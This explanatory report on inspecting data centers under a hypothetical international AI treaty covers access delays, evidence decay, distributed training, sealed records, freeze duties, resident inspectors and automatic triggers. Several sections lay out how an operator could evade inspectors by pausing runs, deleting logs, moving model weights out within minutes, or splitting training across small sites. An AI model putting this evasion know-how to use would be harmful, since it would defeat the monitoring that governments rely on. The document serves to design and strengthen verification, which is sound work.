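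Clusters on the larger scale already exist. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. At that rate, one run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about a month. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to have more than twice this capacity by the end of 2026, which would cut the time to about 15 days.

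On the same forecast, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin could do more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate it would need just over three days for the Grok 4-sized run, so the run could start after notice and finish before inspectors used their right to enter. This is a best case for the operator, because Lee counts runs that go on side by side, and a single run does not speed up in full proportion to the number of chips, which have to keep exchanging results. It is unclear how much a developer could shorten a single run in practice.

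A limit fixed in FLOP would therefore get harder to police over time, even if the treaty's deadlines stayed the same. GPT-4's training run took 95 days. The cluster of 100,000 chips could repeat it in about six days, and about 123,000 chips could do so within the 120 hours.

### Which runs inspectors would find in progress

Inspectors will find a run in progress only if it lasts longer than the access delay plus the time the accuser takes to discover the run and request an inspection. With a 146-day run and a delay of 120 hours, the accuser has about 141 days. With a 15-day run it has about ten days, or six under the test-ban treaty's timetable. Ten days is very little time for a government to notice unusual activity in a foreign data center, work out what it is and decide to make an accusation. The 45 states that questioned Russia about Navalny's poisoning took more than a year to do so.

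The old deadlines would therefore be short enough for inspectors to catch a pre-training run of several months. Inspectors might catch a two-week run if the accuser was already watching the site. They would probably miss a GPT-4-sized run on a modern cluster, since even on 100,000 chips the chemical treaty's timetable would leave the accuser only about a day. They would also miss a final stage as short as DeepSeek's.

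All this assumes that the operator keeps training, but it could pause the run. In a large cluster some hardware is always failing, so developers design their systems to stop and restart. Microsoft AI says its system frequently saves checkpoints, which are copies of the training run's state. The chips copy each checkpoint to the memory of the servers around them, and a separate process writes it to permanent storage while training continues. After a failure, spare machines take over and the job resumes from the last checkpoint.

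An operator can use the same arrangement to hide a run from inspectors. It could train for almost all of the 120 hours before the inspectors entered, then switch the chips to answering users' questions with an older model. Training could resume when the inspectors' 84 hours ran out, so the operator would lose three and a half days out of 146. A more cautious operator that stopped at the first notice would lose eight and a half days (120 + 84 hours). Either way, the inspection would interrupt the violation without exposing it, unless the operator left evidence behind.

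### What five days leave behind

Some kinds of evidence in a data center last much longer than others. The times in the next table are rough judgements that assume the operator starts hiding evidence as soon as notice arrives.

| Evidence | Time needed to remove it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power supply, cooling | months | that the site could hold a large cluster |
| 100,000 chips | a week or more | the most that the site could have computed |
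| 512 chips | hours | the same, for a small cluster |
| A running job | seconds | what the chips are doing now |
| Model weights | minutes | that the model exists, and its size |
| The operator's logs | minutes | which jobs ran, when, and on how many chips |
| Records held by suppliers | depends on who controls them | how much power or equipment the site used |
| What employees know | cannot be deleted | possibly all of the above |

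The hardware is the most durable evidence. With eight chips to a server, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. If a crew could disconnect and load 50 servers an hour around the clock, which is a guess, clearing the building would take more than ten days. The trucks would also appear in the host's record of outgoing vehicles. A cluster like DeepSeek's would be easier to remove, because its 64 servers might fit into a truck or two and leave before anyone started recording.

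Computing power is physical and countable, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists as one of its advantages for verification. By counting a site's chips, inspectors can work out the most computing it could have done. For example, a site with 5,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would need about eight years for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If those chips arrived last year and were not used together with chips elsewhere, the count rules out such a run. A site with 100,000 chips could finish the same run in about five months, so a count would not show whether it had spent that time on a forbidden run or on serving customers.

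Power records narrow this down only a little. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Spread over 102 days, that is an average of about 126 megawatts, and the power or fuel supplier should have a record of it. But a site that serves customers also uses a lot of electricity. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell from power use alone what a determined state is doing with its chips. A government behind the violation may also control the power company.

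Weights, at the other extreme, can be moved in minutes. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second can transfer the 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) of a trillion-weight model in 160 seconds. To continue the training elsewhere, the operator would also need the rest of the checkpoint, which is larger than the weights, but even eight times as much data would take only about 21 minutes. On a link a hundred times slower, the weights alone would take about four and a half hours. Even the INF Treaty's ten hours would therefore give the operator enough time to move the weights out of the building.

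The exit monitoring in the chemical treaty would not help, because the model can leave by cable or in an employee's pocket.

Once Iraq had driven its calutrons away, it could no longer use them at the site. An AI operator can send a copy of a model abroad and keep using the original on site until it needs to remove the evidence. It can then delete the original and still have the model. Inspectors who do find the weights can work out the model's size from them, but not how much data it was trained on. Estimating the computing used requires both figures, as with Microsoft's model above.

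A cluster's logs normally record which jobs ran on which machines and for how long, and a training run also produces a history of its progress. The operator can delete these records in minutes, or claim that it never keeps them for more than a few weeks. Forging them is harder, because a false history has to be consistent with the number of chips, the electricity used and any copies of the records that customers or suppliers hold. A guilty operator would probably prefer deletion, since a missing log is suspicious but inspectors can't use its absence to prove what it contained.

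If the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access applied to a data center, they would make deletion even easier to conceal, because they let the host log off its computers. At a chemical plant, inspectors can still examine pipes and residues, but in a data center the computers hold nearly all the evidence, and the racks of chips look the same whatever they last computed.

Inspectors who enter after five days can therefore still establish what hardware a site contains, but they can establish what it was used for only if someone secured the records beforehand, out of the operator's reach. Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking that nobody has hidden data centers or large collections of chips and accounting for how the known data centers' computing time was used. A late inspection can help with the first task, at least at the site it visits, but on its own it does little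 for the second.

Employees are a partial exception, because they remember what they worked on. Three of the six verification approaches that Baker and colleagues examine depend mainly on people: whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. These need no new technology, but their value is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Syria's insiders, for example, spoke up only after the government fell.

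### Training spread over several sites

The calculations so far assume one run in one place, but developers can also train a single model across several linked data centers. Epoch expects that some may do this openly once their runs are as long as is economical, because linking sites is another way to use more chips. An operator trying to evade an agreement would have a further reason to spread a run across sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that even sites with about 5,000 chips each could be combined for a large run.

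Twenty such sites would match the 100,000-chip cluster. A hundred of them, working together with no loss of efficiency, could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. An inspector at any one of them would count 5,000 chips and correctly conclude that the site alone would need eight years for the run. That count would be of little use for judging what the site could contribute to a run shared across a network.

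An inspection would also barely slow such a run. If one site out of twenty dropped out at the first notice and stayed out until the inspectors left, the run would lose 5 per cent of its capacity for 204 hours, equal to about ten hours' work for the whole network. Operators at the other 19 sites could delete their records once they learned of the notice. To surprise every site, the accuser would have to identify all 20 first and request inspections of them at once. The inspectorate would then need 20 teams, and even one large team is hard to fly in at short notice.

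The sites might not be in the same country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can rent computing capacity in other jurisdictions to get around some forms of verification. The accuser would then need to file requests against several states, including some whose governments did not know what a foreign customer was computing. But a computing provider with nothing to hide could be very useful, since it would have invoices and usage records that the customer cannot delete.

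Spreading the work across sites creates other problems for a violator. The sites have to exchange large amounts of data during training, so slow links between them waste computing time, and companies that carry the traffic may notice it. More people also have to know about the project, or at least help to run it, which gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more chances to expose it. Twenty small sites would protect a state better than one large site against inspectors who arrive at a single address, but it isn't obvious that they would be safer otherwise.

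Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should track chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centers, and that they may have to monitor fairly small sites. Visiting each of the twenty sites in this example just once a year would exceed the 18 annual inspections that New START allowed each side.

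## Proposals for inspecting data centers at short notice

As of December 2026, no treaty gives a state the right to inspect another state's data centers. The proposals for such inspections come from researchers, who mostly assume that governments have already agreed to limit AI development and ask how each could check that the others comply.

### What exists in late 2026

The European Commission comes closest to having inspection powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the Union and evaluate the models itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It has no right to enter a data center outside the Union. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, but either company can withdraw its pledge.

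Later that month, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that reads the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge, and has no provision for other governments to see the results. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month, and they aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

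The United States and China have agreed to a new dialogue on AI, which is due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Before the talks in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the dialogue's aims: to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Inspection was not among them. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but left this out of their written statements, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The think tank IFP wants Washington to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

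### Counting chips at declared sites

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early design for detecting unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers. The training runs are far harder for inspectors to recognize, because they can see a building full of chips but not what the chips are computing.

At a declared site, inspectors would compare the identifier on each chip with the declared inventory and check that the site's total computing power stays under the agreed limit. They would examine the hardware for tampering, then read the chips' activity logs and the records of large training runs. They could come periodically, stay permanently, or arrive on short notice after a suspected violation, as in an OPCW challenge inspection. Wasil and colleagues set no deadline in hours for short-notice inspections.

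Most items on this list concern hardware. To detect a forbidden training run, inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity, and governments would first have to require such chips. Wasil and colleagues accept that an operator might still doctor the logs or hide some hardware. To protect trade secrets, they would give inspectors just enough access to rule out an unauthorized run, without showing them what the chips are working on, but they leave open how to do this. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, a person standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

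*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a narrower task that inspectors could manage, in which they would visit only the largest clusters, pick chips or racks at random, and check the remote monitoring equipment for tampering. The proposal leaves even trial inspections to a fifth phase, after years of milder cooperation, and cites the thirteen years the IAEA took after its founding to agree on a model for its own inspections.

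Random sampling suits these inspections because a large violation needs many machines. If the operator has altered a share *f* of the servers and inspectors examine *n* servers at random, the chance that they miss every altered one is about (1 − *f*)^*n*. With a tenth of the servers altered, 30 checks give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. At a site with 12,500 servers of which only 64 are altered, enough for a cluster like the one that trained DeepSeek-R1, 300 checks would find at least one about 79 per cent of the time. Both figures assume that inspectors recognize tampering in any altered server they examine.

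Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site and install security cameras to check that the chips stay there. Governments could start this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in.

Counting chips does not show what they are doing, but restricting the connections between them can limit how they are used. Chips that share a training run must exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would not need to see the code, so the operator's secrets would be fairly safe.

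This limit would also make a slow inspection harder to exploit. A site with 100,000 chips would have about 780 groups of 128 chips, and an operator who wanted to train a large model would have to recable them under the cameras and change everything back before inspectors entered. Similarly, inspectors have time to reach a uranium enrichment plant because its pipework is slow to alter. The limit would do much less to prevent small runs. DeepSeek's final 80-hour stage used 512 chips, so a single group of 128 could complete it in about 13 days if it worked as efficiently. Scher and Thiergart expect methods of training over slow links to improve, which would weaken the limit over time.

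### Records sealed in advance

The five days inspectors need to get in matter much less if the operator cannot delete or rewrite its records without being noticed. Two large studies from 2025 describe equipment that would produce such records.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. The first uses security features inside the AI chips to log traces of their activity. The second uses network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and the third uses sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people, for example through whistleblowing. Once fully built, each layer should be able to verify compliance on its own, so a state that defeated one would still face the other five.

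The sensors would help verify the operator's account of what its chips have run. The operator declares every job, and the verifier reruns a sample on a separate trusted cluster to see whether the results match. The verifier then checks whether the declared jobs account for the amount of computing that the power readings imply. Taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, whereas the first layer might require operators to replace chips that are not secure enough. Both sides would have to vet the devices beforehand, so inspectors would have substantial work to do long before any suspicion arose. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers have solved a long list of problems.

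Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concentrate on keeping the records confidential. Their method relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It does not reveal the file, but anyone who later receives the file can repeat the calculation and see whether a single character has changed. The procedure has five steps:

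1. A device in the network, or a security feature in the chip, calculates commitments for the code, data and model weights in each computation.
2. The verifier keeps the commitments, and the files stay with the operator.
3. For a check, the operator sends the files in encrypted form to a neutral data center that both sides have built and guard together.
4. The neutral data center recalculates the commitments to confirm that these are the original files.
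5. It runs the verifier's tests on them and releases only the results.

The commitments take up little space. If each of 12,500 servers produced one 32-byte string an hour, a year's worth would total about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The operator could still destroy the files, but it would then be unable to produce data it had demonstrably held.

The main weakness is that a commitment shows only that nobody has changed a record since it was sealed, not that the record was true. An operator could seal a false log or run a forbidden job on chips that no device monitors. The proposed response is to have vetted devices make the commitments instead of the operator, and to compare them with the chip count and power readings. The comparison always leaves some error, and the size of that error determines how much an operator could hide.

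*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company keep a database of the chip-hours used by every workload. Dean and Larsen think a basic version would not withstand serious pressure to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If this means 6 per cent of all chip-hours, a company could hide about 4.3 million of the 72 million chip-hours available each month at a site with 100,000 chips. At that rate, it would need almost five years to hide the 246 million chip-hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. A company with a million chips would need less than six months. DeepSeek's 80-hour stage took about 41,000 chip-hours, roughly one per cent of what a company could hide at the smaller site in a month. Sealed records could therefore expose most very large runs but would easily miss a short final stage.

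Little of this equipment is ready for use. Harack and colleagues think that developers could design, build and deploy devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. They expect new features inside the chips to take several years to spread. They judge that states cannot verify rules on data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Some Nvidia chips already support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this adequate for less sensitive work at a limited scale.

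Engineers are still developing verification tools, as Perrigo (2026) reported in August in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss sensors, repeated computations and related methods (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools are so immature that, for now, a treaty to pause training would probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown would at least be simple to inspect, because inspectors can quickly tell whether a building is drawing power.

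### A duty to freeze on notice

Under the INF Treaty, once inspectors named a base, the host had one hour to stop missiles from leaving it. A similar duty for data centers would require the operator to stop deleting files, save the state of every running job and block large outgoing transfers. An hour would be too long because an operator can send out a model's weights in minutes. Software would therefore have to start these steps as soon as notice arrived.

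The strictest version would stop all computing until the inspectors had finished. Under the chemical treaty's limits of 120 hours before entry and 84 hours inside, a site with 100,000 chips would lose 20.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $41 million for one inspection, and ten times as much at a site with a million chips. Customers would lose their service for more than a week, and a rival government could request inspections just to cause these losses.

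A milder duty would avoid most of the cost. The operator could keep serving customers but would have to preserve everything that was on its machines when notice arrived. The memory of 100,000 H100 chips, at 80 gigabytes each, comes to 8 petabytes, which a site of that size could probably store. A fund could compensate operators after an inspection that found nothing, and the treaty could charge a state that made an abusive request, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

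Even so, the operator would carry out the freeze with no inspector present, so a guilty operator could delete the evidence first and then freeze what was left. If there were sealed records to check against, missing files would show that the operator had broken the duty, which might be easier to prove than the training run itself. A freeze duty is therefore worth having mainly as an addition to sealed records. It would also deal with an operator that paused a run, planning to resume it after the inspectors left, because the run's saved state would still be there when they came in.

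### Resident inspectors

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. Because they would already be on site, they would not need to give notice. They would have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and computing records, and they could question employees and examine the hardware. AI systems could search the large volume of company data for signs of a violation.

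Companies would have to install almost nothing, because they already log their experiments and, according to Choussat and Khoja, mostly record their employees' screens and keystrokes. The inspectors could also enforce more specific rules than a limit on FLOP, because they could see, for example, which skills a company was trying to improve in post-training, or whether it was letting AI systems do AI research on their own. This is the only one of these designs that would have a good chance of catching a run as short as DeepSeek's, since inspectors would see people preparing it.

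It also offers the least protection for secrets. Fear of spying has ruined negotiations before, as *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, partly because every inspection was also a chance to spy, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which needed inspections most.

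Daley argues that AI makes the problem harder. Better analysis software lets inspectors detect more violations from the same data, but it also lets them infer more about everything else. If a treaty restricts the data to prevent this, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the treaty can use it to demand more access. He adds that a country with a large lead may have no reason to accept monitoring at all.

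Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies' secrets are easy for states to steal anyway. Employees change jobs and publish research, insiders take bribes, and hackers break in. This may be true of many research ideas, but a government that loses some secrets to spies still has good reason not to hand over the rest. Access to a company's messages could also reveal its customers' affairs, including those of its own country's armed forces.

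A neutral inspectorate would reduce the danger, especially if it excluded nationals of the two rivals, as challenge inspections exclude nationals of the accusing and accused states. Daley describes a more limited arrangement as a test case. The United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size, companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would request managed access only when the evidence pointed to a violation. Rival inspectors would see much less, but the delay between suspicion and entry would return.

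The next table compares the five fullest designs.

| Design | What inspectors see | When they see it | Needed beforehand | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to declared sites (Wasil and colleagues) | chips, logs, training records | periodically or at short notice | chips with identifiers and activity logs | limited access |
| Low-tech monitoring (Scher and Thiergart) | chip counts, cables, camera footage | continuously after the first visit | cameras, slow links between groups of chips | no access to code |
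| Taps and sensors (Baker and colleagues) | analysis of data traffic and power use | continuously | vetted devices, trusted clusters | confidential analysis |
| Sealed records (Harack and colleagues) | test results | when the verifier runs a check | devices or suitable chips, neutral data center | encryption; only results come out |
| Whole-lab inspection (Choussat and Khoja) | messages, code, logs, staff at work | at once | read-only accounts for inspectors | very little |

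### Inspections that no state has to request

The designs so far mostly leave open who would start an inspection, although governments' reluctance to accuse each other has done more to prevent challenge inspections than slow access has. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an Uppsala University study by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, suggests inspections that don't require one government to accuse another. The study grew out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

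They found that bilateral treaties relied on the parties to inspect each other in 95 per cent of cases and on an institution's inspectors in 4.9 per cent. In multilateral treaties, the institutional share was 47.4 per cent. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors. All ten clauses that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and similar means of observation, and all seven that forbid concealment from them, were in bilateral treaties.

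Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty would need its own inspectorate, relying mainly on continuous monitoring and supported by on-site inspection. The case for an inspectorate is reasonable, but "ten times" makes the precedent sound stronger than it is, since even multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors less than half the time. The percentages also cover only what treaties provide for, so they don't show whether inspectors used their rights or caught anyone.

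The monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with any measurements companies volunteered. Inspectors could visit routinely, after an anomaly or at a member's request. Certain computing anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to accuse another. Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, stations detect tremors automatically, but an inspection still requires a member's request and 30 votes.

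Andersson Sundén and colleagues want automatic triggers because they believe states do not request challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. But states have not requested them against unprotected states either, which strengthens the case for a trigger. A trigger would also save the time a government takes to decide whether to accuse another state.

False alarms could make such a system unworkable. Suppose that the network takes one reading a day at each of 500 sites and wrongly flags one reading in a thousand as suspicious. Inspectors would receive about 183 false alarms a year. To reduce this to 18, the number of inspections New START allowed each side per year, the network could wrongly flag only one reading in ten thousand. Making the trigger less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more violations. Power data alone would be a poor basis for the trigger.

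The inspectorate could respond to an alarm in steps, first asking a question, then requesting sealed records, and visiting only if the records did not explain the reading. Some false alarms might be useful. If inspectors visited a dozen innocent sites every year, a visit would carry little stigma, as with the quota inspections under the missile treaties. Governments would still have to agree on the trigger's settings, and each would want settings that rarely flagged its own data centers. But they would argue about the settings once, before anyone was under suspicion, instead of during every crisis.

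The Uppsala study also lists ways AI differs from older subjects of inspection. Sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge how dangerous a capability is. AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, and the inspection rules would have to be updated to match. Staffing may be the most immediate difficulty, because an inspectorate that wanted resident teams at dozens of sites would be competing with leading AI companies for senior engineers. Those engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year at the companies, whereas inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000.

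### Undeclared sites and refusal

Sealed records, taps and resident inspectors can only work at declared sites. A state that wanted to break an agreement could build a data center and not declare it, much as the Soviet Union did not declare the missiles it had given to its allies.

The best answer is probably to make any undeclared cluster above a certain size a violation in itself, as the design by Wasil and colleagues does with unauthorized data centers. Inspectors would then only have to find the chips, not determine what they had computed. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention's five-day access delay would be short enough for that at a large site, but a cluster of 512 chips could be removed before inspectors entered.

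Someone would still have to find undeclared sites. Choussat and Khoja propose comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the number of chips at declared sites, then using satellite images and electricity data as a further check. They think the United States and China could count existing chips with confidence because so few companies can make them. Wasil and colleagues are more cautious and note that a state could use older chips or make its own. Harack and colleagues want the rules to cover small sites too, in case developers spread training over many of them.

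*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an October 2026 article in Mint by members of a research group, proposes changes to chip production that would make fast inspections less necessary. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make inference-only chips, which run approved models but are impractical for training. Owners would gradually retire the old chips. To go far beyond today's leading models, a violator would then need hundreds of thousands of the old chips for months or years, while pretending to use them for something else. Inspectors could therefore take weeks to arrive and still find the training run in progress.

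The group admits that its pause would last only as long as gains in training efficiency allow. Short training runs would also remain as hard to detect as they are now until the old chips were gone. And the plan depends on the governments that control the chip supply. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview with two of the group's members, notes that the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

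No inspection design can force a state to admit inspectors. If the United States or China refused inspectors or later expelled them, Choussat and Khoja propose that the other slow its AI development through export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Such threats might discourage a refusal, but carrying them out could start the kind of conflict the agreement was meant to prevent. Harack and colleagues suggest that some of the enforcement could be built into the agreement. For example, members could supply new chips only to sites that admit inspectors, so a refusal would cut off a site's supply without anyone having to attack. This would put real pressure on a country that imports its chips, but much less on one that can make its own.
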